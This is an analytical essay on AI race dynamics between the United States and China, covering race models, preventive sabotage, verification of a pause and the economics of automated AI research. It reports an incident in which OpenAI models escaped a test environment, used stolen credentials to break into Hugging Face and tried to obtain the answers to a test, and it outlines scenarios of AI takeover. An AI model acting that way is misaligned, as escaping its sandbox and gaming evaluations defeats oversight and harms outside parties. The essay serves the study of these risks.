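The main objection to all these historical comparisons is that earlier technologies, such as electric motors, did not do research or design better versions of themselves. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but calls it a non sequitur to infer that AI is continuous with past technologies.

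The objection applies to both claims of the diffusion view. When research is faster, a rival falls further behind during any delay in copying. AI might also make itself easier to adopt. Unlike a motor, an AI system might plan a factory's new layout, write the software and teach the staff.

Narayanan (2026) conceded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

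Narayanan explained why he doubts that such a break is near in a September 2026 note, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He argued that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that automating a process need not mean faster progress. He cites software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. He expects the same pattern elsewhere, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work in between, which is hard to write down. Even if AI did learn to improve itself without people, he thinks the remaining bottlenecks would be "external".

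The software precedent is informative, but it covers only about a year, and Narayanan himself says that it guarantees nothing. His reasons for slow adoption also apply least to AI research. The people who build the models are the first to use them, don't need approval from a hospital or regulator to try them in their own work, and already have the chips. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would therefore limit what a country gained from a laboratory's lead in capability, but it would not stop that lead from growing.

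Whether wider adoption can make up for less capable AI depends on how much more useful greater capability makes AI. Suppose the leader's AI is worth 100 units a year to each firm that uses it and the follower's is worth 70. If 30% of firms use AI in the leading country and 60% in the other, and the two economies are otherwise alike, the follower gains 42 units per firm, averaged over all firms, and the leader gains 30. At these adoption rates, the leader gains more only if its AI is worth more than twice as much to each user as the follower's. People who believe in an intelligence explosion expect a gap at least that large. Narayanan's reply is, in effect, that usefulness would rise much more slowly than capability, because clinical trials, building work and changes in the law take time however brilliant the system is.

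That reply is strongest for economic growth, which depends on millions of firms, and weaker where one organisation can use a new system without changing much else. Horowitz gives the example of Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone video. It was comparatively easy to adopt because it didn't threaten pilots' careers or require a new kind of force. Similarly, an intelligence agency that obtained a much better AI system for finding flaws in a rival's software might be able to use it without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt.

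## The case that racing to automate research endangers every state

The argument for a lasting lead assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI systems and that no rival stops it by force. People who think the race endangers every state doubt both assumptions. They think a state could win the race and then lose control of its AI systems, and that a rival expecting to lose might attack before the leader finished.

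### Winning the race and losing control

Many people who fear a loss of control agree with Aschenbrenner about how fast automated research could go. Amadori and colleagues call this group's position the "extinction doctrine". It rejects one assumption of the dominance doctrine, that whoever builds a superintelligence will be able to control it. Some proponents imagine a system that cooperates until it is strong enough to take over. Others imagine companies and governments handing one job after another to AI until people no longer decide anything that matters. In both scenarios, the state that wins the race would lose control along with everyone else.

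The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes two ways automating research could add to the danger. Risks that might have been years away would arrive sooner, and people would see less of the work that produced them. Suppose a laboratory builds a new model every six months and its safety staff need three months to test each one. If research speeds up threefold, a new model arrives every two months, and the staff are still testing the first when the second is ready. They could have AI do the testing, but would then be relying on the kind of system they were trying to check. IFP adds that the situation might get even worse if a model prone to harmful actions took full charge of developing its successors.

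*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. Two of the company's models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

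This is good evidence that a leading laboratory can lose track of its own models, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the models acted only to get a better score and another company stopped them. IFP considers the risks plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

A laboratory could lose control of its AI without any race, but competition gives a laboratory that fears this a reason to continue anyway. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, makes this case in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences may grow as the systems become more capable.

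### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this worry in a model where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

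A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Taken literally, his statement implies an e close to 1.

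In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest version, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and all n teams choose the same level of safety. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. Against that, it adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

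s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race in which teams can skip safety precautions to move faster. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own or its rival's capability, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If capability and skipping precautions matter equally to who wins, half of all races end in disaster. If capability matters twice as much, both teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With five teams instead of two, the risk rises to 60%. That matters for the United States and China because each has several companies at or near the frontier, and those companies are also racing each other.

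More surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities raises the risk. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, again up to 1. With e = 1, a team that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, and a team that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race between two teams.

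| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if neither knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team without this knowledge can respond only to the average race, while a team that sees a rival just behind knows the rival could overtake it by cutting corners on safety, so it cuts corners too. In the last row, however, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, because a team that knows only that it is weak will gamble even when its rival is weaker still.

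If the model is right, spying on a rival's laboratories or publishing figures on research automation could make a close race more dangerous, though how much outsiders can learn in these ways is a separate question. Lower enmity reduces the risk, and so does a long lead. The latter fits Aschenbrenner's wish for the United States to be far enough ahead to use some of its lead to work on safety.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but carelessness can cause delays too. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased AI model involved and restricted its own researchers' access to it. The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A team that underestimated the danger would take fewer precautions than the formulas predict. Finally, the teams in the model cannot bargain with or attack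 each other, as states can.

### Why a rival might strike first

In a simple example, two states share 100 units of power and wealth equally. The first expects its share to fall from 50 to 20 once the second finishes automating its research. It could prevent this by wrecking the second state's data centres now, but it would lose 15 units through the attack and the retaliation, leaving it with 35. Since 35 is more than 20, it attacks unless the second state can credibly promise it at least 35.

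Both states would be better off with a deal. The second state could promise the first 40 and keep 60, which is more than it has today. But once it has the technology, it can take 80, and no court or police force can make it keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can cause a war that both sides would have made concessions to avoid, even if neither misunderstands the other.

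The first state may attack even if it isn't certain that its rival will succeed. If it puts the chance at 50%, and would keep its 50 units if the rival failed, then waiting is worth 35 units on average, the same as attacking. If it puts the chance at 80%, waiting is worth only 26, so it attacks. At 20%, waiting is worth 44, so it waits. The decision depends on what leaders believe about a rival's research, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that the fear that a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike could prompt an attack even if no such strike is technically possible.

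Mueller distinguishes three ways to avert an attack, and each changes a different number in the example. A state can harden or hide its facilities so that an attack will probably fail. A failed attack would leave the attacker with 5 units (its reduced share of 20, minus the cost of 15). If attacks worked only half the time, the average result would be 20, no better than waiting. A state can also threaten retaliation, which raises the cost of attacking. If that cost exceeds 30, the attacker ends up with less than 20 and would do better to wait. Finally, a state can offer reassurance, for example by sharing technology, but to solve the commitment problem the offer must be worth at least 35 and be hard to take back.

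Nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to attack the United States or China openly. Mueller notes that the threat of retaliation is weaker against covert attacks, because the victim of a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination may be unable to show who did it. Preventive action in this competition might therefore begin with a covert attack that makes a rival's training run fail repeatedly for no apparent reason.

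Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another's abilities and intentions and act against threats that don't exist. In her view, a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Armstrong and colleagues' result, which seems to point the other way, concerns a different danger. In the race model, a team that can see a close rival takes more risks with its own AI. More openness could therefore reduce the risk of war while raising the risk of an accident.

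### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a bid for an AI monopoly and think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project, so no state has much reason to try. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run. If those failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they want states to agree on which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities and be more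 open about how they use them.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has limits. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under mutual assured AI malfunction a state has to attack first, based on its own judgement about another state's research.

It is not clear what should trigger such an attack, because research automation has no equivalent of a missile launch. By Anthropic's index, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. A rival would have to decide whether the danger begins at half, at nine-tenths or at some point the index doesn't capture. An early attack would sabotage ordinary product development, but if the rival waits, the target's AI might already be good enough to defend the data centre. The rival would also need to know how far the laboratory had got, and laboratories reveal little about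 that.

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project by force may also struggle to find a suitable target. IFP reports that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that it accessed through a cloud service in Thailand. To stop a project like that by force, the United States would have had to damage a facility in a friendly country, and the company could then have rented chips elsewhere. An attack would also leave intact the laboratory's methods and any copies of the model stored in other places.

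Deniability makes sabotage easier to carry out and harder to contain. A state that expects to avoid blame may sabotage a project that threatens nobody. A laboratory whose training runs keep crashing because of its own software fault may blame a foreign government, and the laboratory's government may respond.

Supporters of the idea can answer some of this. A deterrent that might fail is still enough if it makes a bid for dominance look like a poor gamble. Nuclear powers have often left their red lines vague on purpose. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find them, and spies can recruit the people who work there. Missing some smaller facilities might not matter if the leading projects still needed the large ones.

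Those answers work better against one enormous project that is obviously racing to build superintelligence than against several companies that are each automating a little more of their research every month, which is closer to what is happening. Sabotage also only delays a laboratory, so a rival would have to repeat it. At best, the threat of sabotage might give governments some time to negotiate.

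### The call for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to IFP. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, while every company and every country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

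The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi cites a rough count by Andrew Trask that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore better evidence of what many senior researchers fear than of what most employees think. The companies also have an interest in a rule that binds everyone, since it would protect each of them from falling behind competitors by slowing down alone.

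Some critics thought the letter too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, describes experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilization and those who put it above 90%. He writes that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this way about its safety.

IFP thinks "pacing" could mean almost anything and proposes a conditional version. Experts would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a laboratory crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, making AI safer, or making society better able to withstand AI. IFP says progress under this scheme might still be much faster than today.

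IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead over China from about eight months, by its estimate, to more than two years in the best case. American companies could then spend more of their compute on safety. This makes sense in the race model, where a leader's safety rises with its lead. But a longer lead worsens the commitment problem, because a rival that expects to fall further behind has more reason to act early. A longer lead would be safer only if Washington could also persuade Beijing that it would not use the lead to dominate China.

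### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. IFP suggests using the new US-China AI dialogue to draft common guidelines on research automation and to discuss how each country could check on the other. Trump sounded less interested. On the day of the announcement, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

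Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation there, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's record of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

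Neither an incident channel nor a rule about military decisions would slow a laboratory that was automating its research. The channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, and the rule limits how armed forces use AI.

Each president's position also matches his country's place in the race. The leading country sees a limit as giving up its lead, while China, which is behind, benefits if the leading country slows down. Xi's appeals for cooperation are therefore weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own laboratories.

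An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, may be a better sign of real concern, because the journal is written primarily for Party members. Four days before Trump's remark about guardrails, the essay warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose goals conflict with what people want, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, said that no Chinese outlet as authoritative had used stronger language about existential risk. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese laboratories are still pressing ahead. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

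### What a verification test would have to show

In September, Bessent gave the usual objection to a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An agreement would meet that objection only if each side could check that the other was complying. Otherwise it would reward cheating. If two states promised to hold AI research to its old pace and one secretly ran at three times that pace, it would be 12 months of progress ahead of its rival after six months. The honest state might not find out until the other released a new model or used one against it.

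In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think agreements on AI are especially hard to verify. Military and civilian AI often work the same way, so inspectors would have to examine both military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. This would help less with automated research, which laboratories do on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers.

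IFP describes several technologies that could allow narrower checks. Power meters in a data centre might let inspectors infer what kind of work the chips were doing. Secure components inside the chips could confirm facts about how their owner used them. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of computing jobs to see whether the results matched what the laboratory had declared. An AI system that both sides trusted could examine secret records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. None of these technologies is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on the problem.

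The sampling method is good at catching large-scale cheating, but only on chips that inspectors know about. Suppose inspectors rerun 1% of all jobs and can always recognise a forbidden one. A laboratory that hides 300 forbidden jobs among its legitimate work has a 95% chance of getting caught at least once, while one that hides only 10 has about a 10% chance.

A convincing test would therefore have to include undeclared data centres. IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for them with satellites, spies and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material. The search may get harder every year, as IFP estimates that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold annually. At a tenfold rate, a project that needs 50,000 hidden chips this year would need 5,000 next year.

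The test on declared chips would have to show that inspectors can tell forbidden research from permitted work, including safety research, even when the laboratory is trying to disguise it. False alarms would have to be very rare, because a method that wrongly flags one job in a thousand would produce 100 false accusations a month at a data centre that runs 100,000 jobs a month. Detection would also have to be quick, because at triple pace a cheat gains two extra months of progress for every month it goes unnoticed. The inspectors would have to do all this without learning the laboratory's methods, or neither government would let them in.

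IFP proposes a competition that would test part of this. Each team would get a small cluster of AI chips, sign mock agreements about how to use it and try to build systems that catch violations. The organisers would pay prizes to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved another team had broken one. This is a good design because it rewards people for finding the weaknesses a government would look for. But each cluster would use less than a megawatt of power, a tiny fraction of what a frontier data centre uses, and everyone would know where the clusters were. A winning method would still have to work in a full-sized data centre, against a state that has its own chip engineers and may have undeclared data centres.

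## Whether AI research speeds itself up or slows against its limits

A state's lead in AI would widen fastest if each improvement sped up the next. That happens only if AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists have long studied this growing difficulty in other industries, and most arguments about automated AI research start from their standard equation.

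### The growth equation

The equation comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its AI version, it tracks software efficiency, A, which doubles when a laboratory can reach the same capability with half the compute. As a rough indication of how fast A has grown, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the equation is:

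growth rate of A = A^(−β) × L^λ

L is research labour. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A slows further growth by about 29% unless labour increases. λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

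While people do the research, L grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI could make L grow faster, because doubling efficiency might let a laboratory run twice as many research agents on the same chips. If L doubles whenever A does, each doubling multiplies A's growth rate by 2^λ because of the extra labour and by 2^(−β) because the problems get harder, for a combined factor of 2^(λ−β).

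If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so research speeds up. If β is 0.75 instead, the multiplier is 2^(−0.15), or about 0.90, and research slows down. These changes compound. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take less than four years in the first case and more than eight in the second.

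Taken literally, the first case leads to infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years. *From AGI to ASI* points out that friction in finite systems normally turns this kind of growth into an S-shaped curve long before then. Nobody knows at what point this would happen for automated AI research.

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is above 1, research speeds itself up. In the two cases above, r is 1.2 and 0.8.

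AI research can make rapid progress even while it is slowing down. In an example from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. So a state could gain a large lead in capability even if its research slowed throughout, as long as automation sped it up enough at the start.

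### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r from the years when people did all the work, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought, a research organisation, relied mainly on an analysis by Epoch AI of image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

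Forethought then adjusted these figures because they leave out techniques that laboratories apply after the main training run, and new abilities that don't show up as savings in compute. It thought that including each of these might up to double r, and its best guess became 1 to 4. It then cut this to 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress took place while researchers had a growing supply of chips. The final range runs from a clear slowdown to a very rapid acceleration, and Forethought's adjustments affected it about as much as the data did.

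Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used published papers to measure effort and obtained central estimates above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. But their uncertainty was very wide, and they distrust the data. For instance, language models use residual connections, a design feature inspired by computer vision research, so a count of papers about language misses some of the research behind them.

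Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, also estimated r from industry data. OpenAI's spending on compute had been growing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while efficiency tripled each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96. This calculation ignores what OpenAI learned from academic research, where inputs were probably growing more slowly. Including those inputs would raise r, perhaps past 1.

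Later forecasts add more parameters, some of which are guesses. A critic of Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in capability must increase research effort for progress to keep accelerating by itself. In their main calculation, efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the next tripling to come sooner, those 7 points must more than triple research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

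One estimate is that each one-point rise in AI models' scores has actually made engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, AI research is not yet accelerating by itself.

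The 9% estimate is uncertain. It comes from a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the score of another. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also describes a speed-up that large as very unlikely. Productivity gains also overstate gains in research effort, which includes compute as well as labour. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so the newest models may be closer to the threshold.

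The threshold depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, for all software progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and nothing else in the calculation changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would already exceed it. At 1.5-fold, the threshold would rise to about 40%. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, and it gives little indication of how soon that might change.

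### How much labour helps without more chips

The growth equation leaves out compute, but AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic's research would run at about twice its old pace once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. The gain in pace is smaller because progress depends on compute as well as labour. A simple formula fits that guess:

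pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same chips, four times the labour gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times the pace. A laboratory would also need four times the compute to go four times as fast. These exponents come from a single guess, so they only illustrate the effect. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. If, as they reason, a company spends its money where it expects the most progress, their figures imply an exponent of only about one-third for labour. Four times the labour would then give about 1.6 times the pace.

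This can turn an acceleration into a slowdown. If the number of chips stays fixed and labour has an exponent of 0.55, λ in the growth equation falls to 0.55 times its original value. In the first example above, where λ was 0.6 and β was 0.5, each doubling now multiplies the growth rate by about 0.89 instead of 1.07.

The table shows how three of the estimates of r change. When r is above 1, research speeds itself up even though the laboratory gets no more chips.

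| Estimate of r | No penalty for fixed chips | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and compute: 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Image recognition: 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Top of Forethought's best guess: 4 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Forethought expects a small penalty mainly because better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed for every experiment fell as fast as software improved, the penalty would disappear and the first column would apply. Like Aschenbrenner, Forethought expects AI researchers to waste less compute on bad experiments, and it thinks they could learn more from small trials. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

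But small trials may miss the most valuable discoveries. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, reducing the compute needed for small experiments would not help much, because a laboratory working on frontier models would still need trials close to frontier size. Historical estimates of r may also be too high for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, because every past increase in compute let researchers try methods that had been impractical, and some of those were probably easy to find.

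Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give compute an even larger role. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They checked one part of the model on two open-weight model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found the relationship it predicts between training compute and time horizon. That supports a link between compute and capability, but it doesn't rule out that better AI researchers could make up for slower growth in compute.

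### Whether labour can replace compute at all

The formula with exponents assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, though at an ever-worse rate. Some economists doubt this. Ten thousand researchers sharing one chip, for example, could plan good experiments but run very few of them.

A more general formula has a parameter, ρ, for how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is zero, this becomes the formula with exponents. When ρ is below zero, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on progress, however much of the other is added. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a ρ of −0.2, at which unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. That figure is consistent with giving labour and compute equal weight, which puts the ceiling at 2^5, or 32. If compute had two-thirds of the weight,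 the ceiling with the same ρ would be about 8. With equal weights and a ρ of −1, it would be 2.

Even a maximum speed-up of eightfold would matter in a competition between states, since one year of research would equal eight at the old pace. Aschenbrenner forecasts a tenfold speed-up from about a million times more research effort, which fits a ρ of about −0.3. His forecast could therefore hold even if labour is a poor replacement for compute, but not if ρ is much lower than −0.3. Epoch AI wrote, in a passage Davidson quotes, that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter".

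The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI without a shortage of either halting progress, which is an argument against a low ceiling on how much automation can speed up research. A possible reply is that the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which has grown much less than its total compute because frontier models have grown too. One attempt to settle the question examined how laboratories responded to changes in the relative price of staff and compute, but it was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

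Training time could also be a bottleneck, because a laboratory has to train a better model before it can use it. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, this delay limits how fast gains can build on each other. If each gain in research ability leads to one 1.5 times as large in the next generation, and each generation takes six months, the gains cannot grow by more than half every six months, however fast the research in between goes. Forethought notes that laboratories could shorten the cycle by using some of their efficiency gains to train models faster instead of making them bigger. A laboratory that became 30 times more efficient could train models in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

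Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of old data will add little and want experiments instead. One experiment could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much their discoveries depend on chips. Laboratories could also test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much software progress comes from better data. But testing a method at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

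### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale test of the loop at Weco AI, a company that makes research agents. The researchers changed only the code around the language model, which controls what the agent tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its work. One agent proposed a rewrite of another agent's code. The rewritten agent then worked on a fixed set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and the system kept the rewrite only if the new agent scored better on data it had never seen.

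Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, the system kept two and four rewrites.

The original agent nearly always built on its best solution so far. The rewritten agent switched between five strategies and, every fifth step, tried a different strategy on the best solution. It also kept short summaries of its work instead of the full history. Srikanth and colleagues tested it on four outside benchmarks, where the summaries made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. It did at least as well there as the human-built agent, including on a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the original tasks, so it had probably not just learned to do well on its own test.

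A better research agent is not necessarily better at improving research agents. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues took the agent that the system had reached after 50 steps and put it in charge of further rewrites. They compared three of its runs with three led by the human-built agent. The self-improved agent's runs ended with an average score of 0.780, against 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent seemed to need about half as many steps, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because they could afford only three runs with each agent.

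Both averages finished close to the original run's 0.778, which may mean that the gains were levelling off. Better code can probably improve the results of an unchanged language model only up to a limit. The test was noisy, so that limit might not be 0.78. Testing a rewrite cost far more than thinking of it, even though the improvement involved no training of the underlying language model. That fits the view that the need to run experiments, rather than a lack of ideas, would hold back automated research.

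The levelling-off is clearer in a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people continued to find more.

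Newer models may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* notes that the results exclude models such as Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. An agent that kept making progress at higher levels of spending would be a more useful researcher, but it could still get stuck.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why a real acceleration might be temporary. Suppose half the cost of training comes from calculations that AI can optimise well and half from a process it cannot improve. Even if AI made the calculations free, training would still cost half as much as before, and progress would stall until somebody improved the other half. They expect AI to help most where it can check results quickly and cheaply, such as in making code run faster, and less with new model architectures. AI might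 then improve rapidly at research with easily checked results while its usefulness to the rest of the economy improved slowly.

### What would settle the question

Fast progress alone does not show that AI research is speeding itself up. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a laboratory can progress quickly just by adding chips and staff, and a self-sustaining feedback loop can at first look like ordinary progress. For example, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists an unusually large training run among the possible causes of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

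The measurement that matters is how much faster each generation of AI improves the next when it has no more chips than its predecessor and faces harder problems. A laboratory could test this by giving its newest model and the previous one the same chips, the same month and the same job of making training more efficient. Each would do the job twice, starting once from the previous generation's methods and once from the current ones. With invented results, the efficiency gains might look like this:

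| | Starting from the previous methods | Starting from the current methods |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 10% | 7% |
| Newest model | 16% | 11% |

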